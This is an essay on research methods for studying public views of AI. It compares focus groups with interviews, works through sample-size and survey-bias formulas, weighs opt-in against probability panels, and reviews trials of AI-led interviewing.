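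One member of Group D thought that the system could start from unalterable facts, such as years of schooling, and leave the rest to a counsellor. Another replied that there were no such facts in this field, because everything depended on how you represented a person. A third pointed out that someone with little schooling could still be very educated. They never agreed, and after ten minutes they settled the matter by majority vote. The discussion may be more useful to a researcher than the vote, because it revealed a disagreement that a yes-or-no question about the algorithm would have missed.

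Group A started with one supporter and ended with four. The supporter argued that even a faulty system was better than a counsellor who disliked you, and someone else said that AI was coming whether they liked it or not. One member then voted yes but said they hadn't changed their mind and just wanted the group to agree. Another said yes but was leaning towards no. The members were retired, and some said the system would not affect them. The group had also spent most of its time on the sheets about data and paid little attention to the weights that had changed minds in Group B.

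Schmude and colleagues hesitate to call this groupthink, in which people value agreement so highly that they stop examining the alternatives, because the members voiced their doubts openly. The two reluctant members still conformed, and they voted yes again in the secret ballot a few minutes later. They may have persuaded themselves by then or wanted to be consistent. A private vote is more informative if people also cast one before the discussion, as they did here.

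### The people the system would affect

Groups E and F, mostly people looking for work, had the most trouble. One member said the answer was probably somewhere in the sheets but that they were "too stupid for that". Another didn't know what to add because everything had already been said. A third compared the sheets to letters from a court: "I understand every single word, but I don't understand the context." The members neither helped each other search for information nor gave difficult parts to whoever was best at them, and some gave up trying to understand.

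These eight averaged 1.5 correct answers. Two of the questions had two options and two had three, so guessing would have produced 1.7. Yet their average rating of their own understanding rose from 3.1 to 3.5, about the same as in the other groups. A researcher relying on self-ratings would have concluded that the explanations worked for this group.

Both groups of job-seekers jointly rejected the system, but four of their eight members voted for it in private afterwards. In Group F, four of the five members supported the system before the discussion and three did so after it, yet the group jointly rejected it. Perhaps the supporters didn't care enough to argue, or didn't feel able to. A report that listed only the joint decisions would show that seven of the eight groups opposed the system, but not that job-seekers were divided.

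Schmude and colleagues blame both the texts and the atmosphere. People in Groups G and H knew and trusted each other, and they encouraged each other to continue when the material was hard. In groups of strangers, some people seem to have worried about looking foolish. The researchers suggest starting with an easy task that the group can solve together, assigning someone to argue the other side, and writing the explanations in plain language with the help of job-seekers.

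These participants might have done better alone, with an interviewer who could notice their embarrassment and try a different explanation. We can't tell from the study, because only one of the 12 people interviewed alone was looking for work. That person, a 28-year-old university graduate, got three questions right. It would be a mistake to choose focus groups for people affected by an AI system just because groups are supposed to be more comfortable. Robinson found that even when the topic was fast food, people in groups reported just as much anxiety as people interviewed alone.

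### When chance decides who joins a group

Researchers outside AI have compared interviews and focus groups by assigning people to them at random, which prevents systematic differences between the people in each setting. In *Comparing focus groups and individual interviews*, Guest, Namey and colleagues (2017) did this with 350 African American men in Durham, North Carolina. They placed 310 men in 40 focus groups and interviewed the other 40 individually. The same woman ran all 80 sessions, asking the same 13 questions about health and how the men sought care.

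Researchers asked participants in Durham which health problems were most common in the local African American community. FHI 360, where several of the researchers worked, reports in *Learning about focus groups from an RCT* that the 40 interviews produced 31 different problems and the 40 groups produced 32. Of the 36 problems mentioned overall, 27 came up in both settings. The groups included nearly eight times as many people as the interviews but produced only one more problem. Many researchers expect groups to produce a wider range of answers, and *Exploring the nature of stigmatising beliefs about depression and help-seeking* gives this as a reason for using them.

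Those totals can't show which method needs fewer sessions, because both had brought up nearly all the themes after 40. Researchers usually judge whether they have done enough sessions by saturation, the point at which further sessions bring up few new themes. In *Evaluating Bang for the Buck*, Namey, Guest and colleagues (2016) drew 10,000 random samples of interviews and of groups from the same sessions. It typically took eight interviews or three groups to find 80% of the themes, and 16 interviews or five groups to find 90%. A group session therefore produced more themes than an interview, but three groups contained about 23 men, so each interviewee contributed far more than each group member.

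Interviews took more of the researchers' time than focus groups but cost 20 to 36% less to find the same share of the themes. The saving depends on local prices. To find 80% of the themes, interviews are cheaper if a focus group costs more than 2.7 times as much as an interview. To find 90%, they are cheaper if it costs more than 3.2 times as much. A group of eight will often cost more than that because researchers have to recruit and pay eight people, but groups could be cheaper where the interviewer's time is expensive and participants cost little.

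Guest and colleagues counted how often men in 40 focus groups and 40 interviews revealed something highly personal, illegal or stigmatised about themselves without being asked. All ten types of disclosure were more frequent in the groups, and the difference was statistically significant for four of them. Mental illness, for example, came up 15 times in groups and six times in interviews. FHI 360 suggests that once one man had shared something personal, others may have felt more comfortable doing the same.

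However, the count is per session, and a group had nearly eight men. If each of them had been as likely to mention mental illness as a man interviewed alone (six in 40, or 15%), it would have come up in about 29 of the 40 groups. So mental illness was more likely to come up in a group than in an interview, but each man in a group was less likely to mention it. The men in groups also had less time to speak, so they weren't necessarily holding back. The interviewer was white, which may have made some men more guarded alone with her than among other African American men.

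Some of the same researchers later ran a similar study of women's views on medical risk in pregnancy, with 48 interviews and 24 groups containing 123 women. *Comparing Interview and Focus Group Data Collected in Person and Online* reports that groups whose members typed their answers were more likely to include someone who disagreed with an earlier speaker than groups whose members could see each other. The researchers urge caution because they tested many differences and this one might be due to chance. If the difference is real, typing would be a simple way to reduce conformity. Typing didn't noticeably change which themes came up.

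These experiments can't show which setting better helps people understand AI. The men in Durham already knew about health problems in their community, and nobody had to explain a complicated choice to them. Pooling knowledge may help more when each person starts with very little, but a confident mistake may also spread more easily when nobody else in the group can correct it.

### Choosing between them

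NNLM (2016), a network of American medical libraries, argues in a blog post that either interviews or focus groups will do for many studies, so researchers can choose by cost and convenience. That is sensible advice for studies that aim to list people's concerns about AI. The Durham results suggest that a modest number of interviews will find most of these concerns for less money.

Individual interviews are the safer choice when researchers need to know what each person thinks about a technical option. The interviewer can check one person's understanding without anyone else supplying the answer, and the reply doesn't depend on who spoke first. For example, if a hospital must choose between a more accurate diagnostic system and one that explains its diagnoses, an interviewer could find out whether a patient realises that the explanations come with more wrong diagnoses. In a group, a patient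 who didn't realise this might simply agree with someone who did.

Interviews are also better when speaking openly could harm someone. *Tell people and lose what I have*, a study of an mpox outbreak in Sierra Leone, interviewed survivors only individually because the conversation would cover genital symptoms and suspected sexual exposure. Health workers, contact tracers and other community members also met in groups, which showed the community's shared understanding of the disease. A study of benefit claimants flagged for fraud by an algorithm could divide its participants the same way.

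Focus groups are most useful for learning which arguments people find persuasive and where they disagree about the values behind a choice. For this purpose, a sharp disagreement is more useful than a unanimous vote. Group D's dispute over whether facts about a person can be neutral would be hard to get from three separate interviews, because each speaker was responding to the others.

Studies that use both interviews and focus groups have to choose which comes first. *Cancer patients' experiences with immune checkpoint modulators* started with focus groups to get a quick overview of patients' experiences, then interviewed different patients in more depth. This order works well when the researchers don't yet know what to ask. If the same people take part in both, it makes more sense to interview them first, to record what they understand and prefer before they hear anyone else. A short private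 interview after the group would then show which arguments had changed their minds and whether anyone had only gone along with the rest.

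## Sample size and who takes part

In Durham, 16 interviews were enough to find 90% of the themes that came up across all 40, but they would have been far too few to estimate what share of the men held any one view. Finding out which views exist and estimating how common they are require different numbers of people, chosen in different ways.

### Finding the views that exist

Suppose that a share p of the public holds a view and a researcher interviews n people picked at random. The chance that one interviewee doesn't hold the view is 1 − p, and the chance that none of them does is (1 − p)^n. The chance of including at least one person who holds it is therefore

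1 − (1 − p)^n

If 10% of people hold a view, there is a 72% chance that at least one of 12 interviewees will hold it, and a 96% chance that at least one of 30 will. Finding rarer views takes many more interviews.

| Share of people who hold the view | Chance with 12 people | Chance with 30 | Chance with 60 | People needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 97% | Over 99% | Over 99% | 11 |
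| 10% | 72% | 96% | Over 99% | 29 |
| 5% | 46% | 79% | 95% | 59 |
| 1% | 11% | 26% | 45% | 299 |

These are the chances of hearing a single view. If the public holds 20 unrelated views, each shared by one person in ten, there is only a 42% chance of hearing all of them in 30 interviews. One mention of a view may also be too little to work with. Guest, Namey and Chen (2020), in *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research*, cite a calculation that a researcher needs 29 people for an 80% chance of hearing a view held by one person in ten at least twice.

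Real interviews uncover fewer views than the formula predicts, because people don't mention everything they think. If only half of those who hold a view mention it, a view held by 10% of people will come up in only 5% of interviews, and the chance of hearing it from 12 people falls from 72% to 46%. Good follow-up questions bring out some of the views people would otherwise not mention.

The formula also assumes that people are independent, which members of a focus group are not. Five groups of eight contain 40 people. If they were independent, there would be a 99% chance of including someone with a view that one in ten people hold. But if everyone in each group voiced the same opinion, the researcher would have only five chances to hear that view, and the probability would drop to 41%. Real groups fall between these extremes. Wutich, Beresford and Bernard (2024), in *Sample Sizes for 10 Types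 of Qualitative Data Analysis*, report that people are more forthcoming in focus groups about sensitive health problems but less so about politically sensitive topics. A discussion of AI in policing or welfare is probably closer to the political kind.

### When further interviews bring little that is new

Researchers rarely know p in advance, so most rely on saturation instead. In *How Many Interviews Are Enough*, Guest, Bunce and Johnson (2006) measured how many interviews it took to reach saturation. They used interviews with 30 women in Ghana and 30 in Nigeria, all at high risk of HIV, about how women discuss sex and how honestly people answer researchers' questions about it. They analysed the transcripts six at a time and counted the new codes, or labels for themes, that they needed for each batch.

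The first six Ghanaian interviews produced 80 of the 109 codes found across all 30, and the first 12 produced 100, or 92%. The 30 Nigerian interviews then added five codes, one of which was new in substance.

This result made 12 a popular sample size, but it came from women who had a lot in common and answered the same questions in the same order. According to *Characterising and justifying sample size sufficiency in interview-based studies*, the researchers noted that more varied participants or a broader subject would probably require more interviews.

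The 92% is also a share of the codes found in 30 interviews, which may not cover all the views that such women in Ghana hold. If 2% of these women hold a view, there is a 55% chance that none of 30 randomly chosen women will hold it, and the total will then omit it too. Guest, Namey and Chen point out that, by this measure, any finished set of interviews reaches 100% saturation at its last interview.

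They propose a running check instead. The researcher counts the themes in the first few interviews, then counts how many new ones the next two or three add. If the first six interviews produce 40 themes and the next two add two more, the new themes equal 5% of the original number, which is low enough to stop under the looser of their two thresholds. This check is easy to do and report, but it mainly detects when the common themes have run out. If one person in ten holds a particular view, there is still a 43% chance that none of the eight people interviewed holds it.

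Hennink and Kaiser (2022), in *Sample sizes for saturation in qualitative research*, reviewed 23 articles on how many interviews or focus groups it takes to reach saturation. Apart from a few outliers, studies that used real data reached it within 9 to 17 interviews or four to eight focus groups. Nearly all of these studies concerned health, and most involved one type of person, such as patients with the same disease. One study needed up to 24 interviews to understand the themes fully rather than just list them, and another needed 20 to 40 to find themes that ran across four countries.

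Twelve interviews is a poor default for studying what the public thinks about AI, because the public is more varied than the patients of one clinic and AI is a broader subject than one disease. Wutich and colleagues also cite estimates of 30 to 67 for web interviews, and 55 to 75 for cognitive interviews that aim to find most of the serious problems in a draft questionnaire. Gallup held 48 interviews about its AI questions across four countries, which is below the range for cognitive interviews.

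Bad interviewing can even lead to early saturation. If interviewers ask few follow-up questions, people give short, similar answers, and nothing new seems to come up. Wutich and colleagues call the resulting confidence "a dangerous proposition".

Braun and Clarke, in *To saturate or not to saturate*, question whether saturation is a useful basis for choosing a sample size. One difficulty is that the analyst decides what counts as a theme. Someone who files every remark about work under "jobs" will run out of new themes sooner than someone who separates fear for one's own job, fear for one's children and anger at employers. Hennink and Kaiser, who defend saturation, are just as critical of formulas, which they think lend studies a "misleading veil of scientific authenticity" because interviewees are seldom a random sample and nobody knows p. Both objections are fair, but researchers still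 have to choose a number when they budget. The saturation studies suggest a starting point, and the formula is a useful reminder of which views a sample of that size will probably miss.

Choosing people deliberately can help more than adding interviews. *(I Can't Get No) Saturation* (van Rijnsoever, 2017) found in simulations that recruiting people likely to contribute something new reached saturation much more efficiently than picking people at random. Suppose that 1% of all adults, but 20% of people who claim benefits, worry that an algorithm will wrongly accuse them of fraud. A random sample of 12 adults would have an 11% chance of including someone with this worry, compared with 93% for a random sample of 12 claimants.

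Claimants are not typical of the country, so interviews with them can't measure how common an opinion is nationally. A random sample of twelve people would be little better. If three of them mentioned a worry, the share of the population who shared it could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 57%.

### Estimating how common a view is

For a random sample of n people, of whom a share p give a certain answer, the usual margin of error is

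1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

If researchers repeated the survey many times, about 95% of their results would be within the margin of error of the true figure. The margin is widest when opinion is evenly split, so pollsters normally quote it for that case (p = 0.5). With 1,000 people, it is ±3.1 percentage points. Halving the margin takes four times as many people.

The number of people a survey needs hardly depends on the size of the country, provided they are sampled randomly. In *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, Meng (2018) compares random sampling to tasting soup. A spoonful is enough for a pot of any size if the cook has stirred it well.

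Weighting widens the margin of error because it makes some answers count for more than others, so the result depends more heavily on fewer people. The design effect measures this loss as the factor by which the variance grows. With a design effect of 1.5, 1,000 weighted answers are only as precise as 667 unweighted ones, and the margin rises from ±3.1 to ±3.8 percentage points.

For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024, with a margin of error of ±1.6 percentage points. An unweighted random sample of the same size would have a margin of ±1.3 points. The difference implies a design effect of about 1.4, so the survey was roughly as precise as an unweighted random sample of 3,700 people.

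Large samples are worth their cost mainly for studying subgroups. A survey of 1,000 people might include 100 aged 18 to 24, and the margin of error for that group would be ±9.8 points even without weighting. Comparing two groups of 100 is even less precise, because both figures have a margin of error. The figures would have to differ by about 14 points for a researcher to be reasonably sure the gap wasn't due to chance.

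All these margins cover only chance differences between a sample and the population. In Pew's survey, 91% of the invited panel members took part, but the response rate falls to 3% once Pew counts the people who declined to join the panel or later dropped out. If the other 97% think differently about AI in ways that the weights don't correct, the true error is larger than 1.6 points.

### Why a huge sample can still be wrong

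Meng derived a formula for the error that results when some kinds of people are more likely to take part than others. Give each person in the population a 1 if they take part and a 0 if they don't. The average answer among participants then differs from the average in the whole population by the covariance between taking part and the answer, divided by the share of the population that takes part. Writing the covariance as a correlation turns this into

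error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

The symbols are:

- ρ, the correlation across the whole population between taking part and giving a particular answer. It is zero if the two are unrelated.
- N, the number of people in the population.
- n, the number who take part.
- σ, the standard deviation of the answers in the population, which measures how much people differ. For a yes/no question it is √(p(1 − p)), so it is 0.5 when opinion is evenly split.

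The formula is exact, provided that people's recorded answers are accurate. It needs no assumption about how the participants came to take part.

If 80,000 volunteers from a country with 260 million adults answer a yes/no question about AI, the country is evenly split, and ρ is 0.005, then √((N − n)/n) is 57 and the error is 0.005 × 57 × 0.5 = 0.14, or 14 percentage points. In the survey, 64% would say yes, with a reported margin of error of about ±0.3 points. A random sample of about 12 people would typically be as accurate.

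A correlation of only 0.005 can do this much damage because, in this example, it makes people who would say yes 1.8 times as likely to volunteer as those who would say no. About 4 in 10,000 of the first group take part, compared with 2.2 in 10,000 of the second. That difference is plausible if the invitation appears inside an AI product, where enthusiasts are more likely to see it. Anyone who used Anthropic's 80,508 interviews with Claude users to describe the general public would face this problem and would have no way of knowing the value of ρ.

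If the researchers recruit another 80,000 volunteers in the same way, people who would say yes will still be 1.8 times as likely to join. The survey will still report 64%, but the margin of error will shrink to about ±0.2 points, making the wrong answer look even more certain. Even if ρ stayed at 0.005 as the sample grew, getting the error down to one point would take 15 million volunteers. *unrepresentative big surveys (2021)*, a post on a statistics blog, describes why people mistakenly expect more data always to help. Data on 99% of a population would give a nearly perfect answer despite some bias, but even the largest opinion surveys reach only a tiny fraction of the population.

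Random selection works because it keeps ρ small, typically around 1/√N. For 260 million adults, that is 0.00006, about 80 times smaller than in the example.

Using a large study of the 2016 American election, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between reporting a voting preference and supporting Donald Trump. The correlation was negative because Trump's supporters were slightly less likely to report their preference. With that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400.

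He could estimate ρ only because the election revealed the true result. A sample contains no direct information about the people who are missing from it. There is no official count of how many people worry about AI, so researchers can't calculate ρ for a survey of opinion on AI, however large the survey is.

### A test against vaccination records

Vaccination is one of the few subjects on which researchers can compare large surveys with an official count. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) makes this comparison for three online surveys that asked American adults whether they had received a COVID-19 vaccine. The table shows how far each survey's estimate was from the government's figures by mid-May 2021.

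| Survey | Typical number of answers | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a round | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 a round | 4.2 points |

The smallest survey's margin of error included the official figure in 10 of 11 rounds. In April, the Facebook survey was no more accurate than a random sample of fewer than ten people. The official records also contain errors, but Bradley and colleagues allowed for errors of 5% and 10%, and neither could explain the gap.

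Both large surveys invited people at random, so the skew in their samples came from whom they could invite and who replied. Delphi-Facebook could reach only active Facebook users. It also did not weight by education, so people with no more than a high school education made up 21% of its weighted sample, compared with 39% of adults. The other two surveys found that people without a degree were less likely to have had a vaccine.

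Weighting by education was not enough either. The Household Pulse survey could contact only the households for which the Census Bureau had a phone number or email address, about 81% of those on its list. People with no more than a high school education were 14% of those who answered, and weighting nearly tripled their share to 39%. The survey's design effect was between 4.4 and 4.8, and its vaccination estimate was still 14 points off. The few who answered were apparently more likely to be vaccinated than similar people who didn't. The Axios-Ipsos panel had recruited people by post and lent tablets to those without internet access, and people with no more than a high school education made up 35% of its sample before weighting.

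Researchers sometimes defend a biased survey by saying that it can still show trends and differences between places. Delphi-Facebook's organisers said comparisons were its main purpose, although they also published national estimates. In this case the errors grew over time, from a few points in January, so the trend was wrong too. The large surveys' rankings of the states correlated only weakly with the official ranking in March (0.31 and 0.26), but much more closely by May (0.78 and 0.74). Comparisons between places can therefore be fairly accurate even when bias makes the national figure badly wrong, but it is hard to know when this is the case.

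### Panels that anyone can join

Most online polls use an opt-in panel, a pool of people who signed themselves up to answer surveys, usually for small payments. The polling company then applies quotas or weights to make the sample resemble the population. A probability panel also questions the same people repeatedly, but people can join only if they are randomly invited.

Roser excluded opt-in polls when comparing surveys of American opinion on AI because their results can be badly biased. In one such poll, 20% of American adults under 30 said that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew asked its own probability panel the same question, only 3% of that age group agreed.

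Some of the gap may come from real differences between the samples, but careless or dishonest answers could explain all of it. If 3% is right, the gap would appear if 18% of the people in the opt-in poll agreed with every statement they saw, perhaps to finish quickly and collect the payment. Careless answers distort estimates of rare views the most. When half of the public holds an opinion, people who pick yes or no at random hardly change the result.

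Surveys about AI often ask about rare experiences. The Ada Lovelace Institute used a probability panel and found that 7% of people in the UK had used a mental health chatbot. If one respondent in ten had answered yes to every question, the figure would have been 16%, making a small group of users look like a sizeable market. Opt-in panels are more reliable for experiments that show different texts to random halves of the same sample, because careless respondents end up in both halves.

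Participants can now also submit AI-written text as their own answers. In the summer of 2023, Tahaei and colleagues paid 300 people from an online platform to write about the benefits and risks of AI. After removing six people who failed attention checks, they threw out 12 responses, or 4%, that they judged to have been written by an AI model or copied from the internet.

The researchers can't have caught every AI-written answer by eye, and doing so was easier in 2023 than it is now. Language models now write more like people, and AI agents can complete a whole questionnaire by themselves. Attention checks offer little protection because they test whether a respondent is reading, which AI agents can do. The researchers also had about 211 words from each of the 300 people to judge, whereas a ticked box gives no sign of whether a person or an AI ticked it.

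Answers from a language model may all lean the same way, unlike random clicks. If a model wrote 4% of the answers to a question on which people were evenly split, and all of them were yes, the result would move by two points. Removing such answers also biases a survey about AI, because people who let a chatbot fill in the form are keen users of AI, and the survey then undercounts them. Probability panels are harder for fake respondents to enter, because nobody can sign up for a hundred accounts, but a genuine member can still hand the questions to a chatbot.

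### People who are offline

The error from leaving a group out is its share of the population multiplied by the difference between its views and everyone else's. Suppose an online survey can't reach 10% of adults, and 30% of that group are comfortable with AI helping to decide benefit claims, compared with 60% of other adults. The survey result will be 60%, while the true figure is 57%. That three-point gap is about the same size as the margin of error for a sample of 1,000 people, but a bigger sample won't reduce the gap. Weighting by age won't necessarily help either, because 75-year-olds who enjoy online surveys then stand in for those who have never used the internet, whose views may differ.

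People with low digital skills seem to think differently about AI. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey, they made up 27% of those who would not want to use a language model to help with a job application, compared with 16% of those who had used one for this or were open to it.

The institute designed that survey with The Alan Turing Institute, partly to hear from people surveys tend to miss. They compared nine survey providers and chose the National Centre for Social Research's panel, whose members had all been invited at random. In October and November 2024, they invited 5,650 members, and 3,513 (62%) took part. Most answered online, but 222 answered by phone because they didn't use the internet or preferred not to. About two-thirds of those 222 had low digital skills, meaning they could do none of the listed tasks in at least one basic area, such as communicating or making transactions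 online.

The researchers also oversampled, deliberately including more people from certain groups than a random sample would contain. Suppose a group makes up 4% of the population. A random sample of 1,000 will include about 40 of its members, and the margin of error for them will be ±15 points. If the researchers interview another 160 members, the margin falls to ±7 points. For national results, they give each of the 200 a fifth of the weight of other respondents, so the group still has a 4% share. The extra 160 interviews add little to the precision of the national figure, but they allow the researchers to report results for the group itself.

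The final sample included 962 people with low digital skills, 1,319 on low incomes, 433 Asian people and 198 Black people. The target for each ethnic group had been 380, which would give a margin of about ±5 points before weighting. The panel had only 353 Black members, so the researchers invited all of them and still got little more than half the target. The margin for 198 people is about ±7 points, which was narrow enough to show that concern about police use of facial recognition was higher among Black people (57%) than in the general public (39%), but would be too wide for most comparisons within the group.

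Even this survey probably has too few people with low digital skills. The panel held little information about its members' skills, so the researchers had to recruit by how often people used the internet and whether they tended to answer by phone. Frequency of internet use would not have identified someone who goes online every day but can't fill in an online form. The survey's broad ethnic categories also combine groups with different experiences, such as people of Bangladeshi and Chinese backgrounds.

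### What "representative" means

Most academic surveys about AI are less careful about who takes part. Tahaei and colleagues reviewed 44 papers that reported public surveys on AI and aimed for a representative sample or a wide reach. The median sample was 607 people, which would give a respectable margin of error of ±4 points if the samples were random, but 10 of the papers didn't report where the participants came from. Fourteen claimed representative samples.

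In 38 of the 44 studies, the researchers did not report testing their materials before collecting data, which suggests that participants gave no feedback at the design stage, though some researchers may have run a test without mentioning it. Such feedback can reveal ambiguous wording. When Tahaei and colleagues were preparing a question that asked for a "story" about AI, a person who knew Japan well told them that readers there might take the word to mean either a factual event or gossip.

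They mainly criticise researchers for using "representative" so loosely that it creates an illusion of rigour. A sample may match the census on age and sex and still misrepresent small groups. They cite British health surveys that were all described as nationally representative. One found that 1% of Bangladeshi women smoked and another found 6%, although the surveys had similar results for the white majority. Large international projects can mislead in the same way. The Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should save, gathered 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories, but most came from North America, Europe and parts of South America.

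Tahaei and colleagues are also frank about the limits of their own survey, which sampled about 50 English speakers from one country on each of six continents.

The review covered only academic papers, mostly from 2022 and 2023, and left out polling organisations such as Pew and Gallup. It is good evidence of sloppy habits in research on AI, but it doesn't show that national polls share them. It makes little sense to call a sample representative without saying of whom and for what purpose. Meng's work supports this point, because ρ depends on the question, so a sample that is nearly perfect for one question can be badly wrong for another.

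Survey researchers can accept much of this and still defend random samples. Roshni Modhvadia of the Ada Lovelace Institute, who worked on the UK survey, lists "voices getting lost within a nationally representative framing" among the problems of its first round. That round covered 17 uses of AI by asking different people different questions, so even fewer members of small groups answered each one. For the second round, the researchers kept the random panel, added the extra interviews, and asked everyone the same questions. They had to cut the number of uses to eight to keep the survey short enough.

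This deals with the complaint that the average hides the views of small groups. Tahaei and colleagues also object that the people in a survey usually have no say in the questions, and no sampling method can change that. They suggest that researchers choose the topics and wording with the communities concerned. Researchers could do that with a few dozen people and then put the questions to a random sample.

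## Interviews led by AI

Interview studies stay small mainly because every conversation takes an interviewer's time. AI-led interviews remove that limit by having a language model ask the questions and follow-ups by text or voice. Anthropic interviewed 80,508 people this way in one week of December 2025. At 10 to 15 minutes each, those interviews would have taken one person working 40 hours a week roughly seven to ten years.

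### How the interviews work

Researchers write a topic guide, as they would for a human interviewer, and put it in the model's prompt with rules about how to behave. *AI Conversational Interviewing* (Wuttke, Lang and colleagues, 2026) includes the prompts used to interview people in Germany about migration. The guide opens with a general question about the person's views, then covers the experiences behind those views, the typical immigrant, the political parties and the measures the person would like. The model had to cover every topic, but also follow up on whatever the person raised before moving on.

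A longer version of the prompt added rules about neutrality and follow-ups. The model could say "I understand" but not "That is an important thought". After each answer, it had to judge whether anything needed clarifying and whether it had already asked enough about the subject. If someone called migration "complicated", it could ask what they meant. The longer prompt made no significant difference to the results, although the researchers didn't check whether the model behaved differently.

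Some systems give the model less freedom. *AInterviewer* (Gårdhus, Vitsakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that can ask the main questions word for word, which makes interviews easier to compare. The model writes the follow-ups and can reword a main question if someone has misunderstood it. Separate checks determine whether the person has already answered a question, is refusing to answer, or has been asked enough follow-ups.

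Voice interviews add the risk of mishearing. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (Tirumala, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best speech recognition gets about 5% of English words wrong, but that the average error rate is about 10.9% when transcribing live conversation in real time. Researchers can transcribe a recording again afterwards, but the model will already have based its follow-up questions on what it misheard. Voice systems are also poor at detecting emotion, so they may miss that someone is upset or joking.

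In a full AI-led interview, the person can take the conversation somewhere the researchers hadn't planned. In a survey with an open text box, people write an answer and get no response. Some surveys add an automatic follow-up, which gets more detail on one answer. When someone writes that technology can be stressful, a chatbot might ask for a recent example, or what "stressful" means to them. Jacobsen, Cox and colleagues (2025) tested such follow-ups with 64 people in *Chatbots for Data Collection in Surveys*. Second Raven's question about what people had been picturing when they judged AI products was a similar follow-up.

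### A trial in Germany

In September and October 2025, Wuttke and colleagues recruited people from two opt-in panels and randomly assigned 1,039 of them to a voice interview, a text chat or a choice between the two. The interviews lasted about ten minutes on average. Everyone then went on to a standard survey, which included all the migration questions from the German Longitudinal Election Study, a large academic survey of voters.

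The analysis included only 571 people (55%). The researchers lost about a quarter of the original group because participants had to type in a code linking their interview to their survey, and many records didn't match. Others quit or gave fewer than five replies. Dropout was concentrated among people told to use voice. Of the 346 people who could choose their format, 72% picked text. The analysis kept 57% of people who were given or chose text and 52% of those who were given or chose voice, but these figures mix people who quit with people whose records didn't match.

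The 571 participants in the analysis rated the interviewer above the midpoint of the scale for being polite, clear, motivating, impartial and compassionate, though compassion scored somewhat lower than the rest. Most said the interview let them express their views better than the survey did. These ratings come mainly from people for whom the technology worked. Only 1% of the 571 had major problems starting the interview, compared with 31% of those left out.

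Many participants said they would prefer a standard survey next time, especially those who had typed their answers. Typing seems to have tired people, because their replies got shorter after about the tenth exchange. People who chose to answer by voice strongly preferred the AI-led interview, and they produced 609 words on average, about twice as many as people who typed.

The typed interviews had a median length of 222 words, only slightly more than the roughly 211 words per person that Tahaei and colleagues got by asking people to write about the benefits and risks of AI. The studies differed in subject and language, but a chat with an AI doesn't automatically produce much more material than a well-designed text box.

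### What the fixed questions missed

The standard survey included a question about whether immigrants threatened German culture, but the interview transcripts showed that people, unprompted, talked more about government failure, social cohesion and border control. A survey can measure how many people agree that their culture is under threat without showing that they seldom bring it up themselves.

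People with similar positions also gave different reasons. On an 11-point scale from making immigration easier to restricting it, supporters of the centre-left SPD averaged 5.2 and supporters of the pro-business FDP averaged 6.6. Social cohesion took up 19% of what SPD supporters said, compared with 9% for FDP supporters, who typically began with the labour market. The gap between supporters of the far-right AfD and the left-wing Die Linke was larger. Humanitarian concerns made up 1% of what AfD supporters said and 12% of what Die Linke supporters said.

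Wuttke and colleagues present these party differences as illustrations rather than estimates for the whole population. The study also had no group that answered a single open question in a text box, so it can't show how much the follow-up questions contributed to the differences. An FDP supporter might well have written about the labour market without an interviewer. For a researcher with a limited budget, comparing AI interviews with an open text box would be more useful than comparing them with fixed questions.

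The trial is also only indirect evidence about interviews on AI, because it asked about migration. Most Germans have heard arguments about migration for years and have something to say about it. Wuttke and colleagues leave open whether the method would work as well on technical subjects that people rarely think about.

Changing the model can also change how interviews are conducted. OpenAI released GPT-5 shortly before the study, but it did worse in pretests than the older GPT-4o. It lost focus and asked too many follow-up questions, which made the interviews far too long. The researchers had written their prompts for GPT-4o, so they went back to it. Later models may be much better interviewers, but a study that repeats the same interview guide with a new model could mistake the effects of that model for a change in public opinion.

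### AI and human interviewers compared

In *Can AI interview?* (October 2026), Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues randomly assigned university students to a human or an AI interviewer. The study covers 41 interviews about asking for help with academic work, all done by text chat with the same interview guide. The students knew which kind of interviewer they had. The two human interviewers had training in interviewing but weren't experts. The AI was a small model that ran on a local computer.

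| Average per interview | AI interviewer | Human interviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 31 | 14 |
| Characters written by the student | 3,244 | 1,968 |
| Characters per answer | 112 | 150 |
| Relevance, from 1 to 5 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Specificity, from 1 to 5 | 3.6 | 3.8 |

The AI collected 65% more text in about the same time because it took 3 seconds to produce a question, while the human interviewers took 39. That advantage would probably shrink in a spoken interview, where people don't have to type. The number of questions also depended on the guide, which allowed up to 44. Seven of the 20 AI-led interviews reached that limit.

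Nearly every answer was relevant, whether an AI or a human asked the question. Specificity, the amount of concrete detail in an answer, was slightly higher with human interviewers, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The sample was too small to show that the two were equally good. The true advantage for human interviewers could be as much as 0.7 points, a large difference on a five-point scale.

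Five students skipped a total of 22 questions, and all five had the AI interviewer. They may have felt less rude ignoring a machine, or the repeated follow-ups may have annoyed them. The AI also malfunctioned on the first day, repeating questions and in one case producing long passages unrelated to the interview. The researchers discarded the four affected interviews and revised the system, so the results cover only the revised version.

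The small model probably isn't the best interviewer available, but it lets researchers keep confidential answers on their own computers and use exactly the same model again in five years.

The study doesn't show that AI can match an expert interviewer, and Guven and colleagues recommend experts wherever researchers can afford them. Wuttke and colleagues cite a 2025 case study by Alejandro Cuevas and colleagues in which experts obtained richer data than AI interviewers did, and several studies in which AI performed about as well as student interviewers. AI therefore looks like a reasonable substitute, at least in text interviews, for a project that would otherwise train students to follow a guide.

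### What people tell an AI about AI

Anthropic (2025) first tested its tool, Anthropic Interviewer, on 1,250 people with jobs, whom it recruited through crowdworking platforms. Of these, 1,000 came from a general mix of occupations, 125 did creative work and 125 were scientists. Claude helped plan the questions, interviewed each person by text for 10 to 15 minutes and helped analyse the transcripts. In the general group, 55% expressed anxiety about AI's effect on their future and 69% mentioned social stigma around using AI at work.

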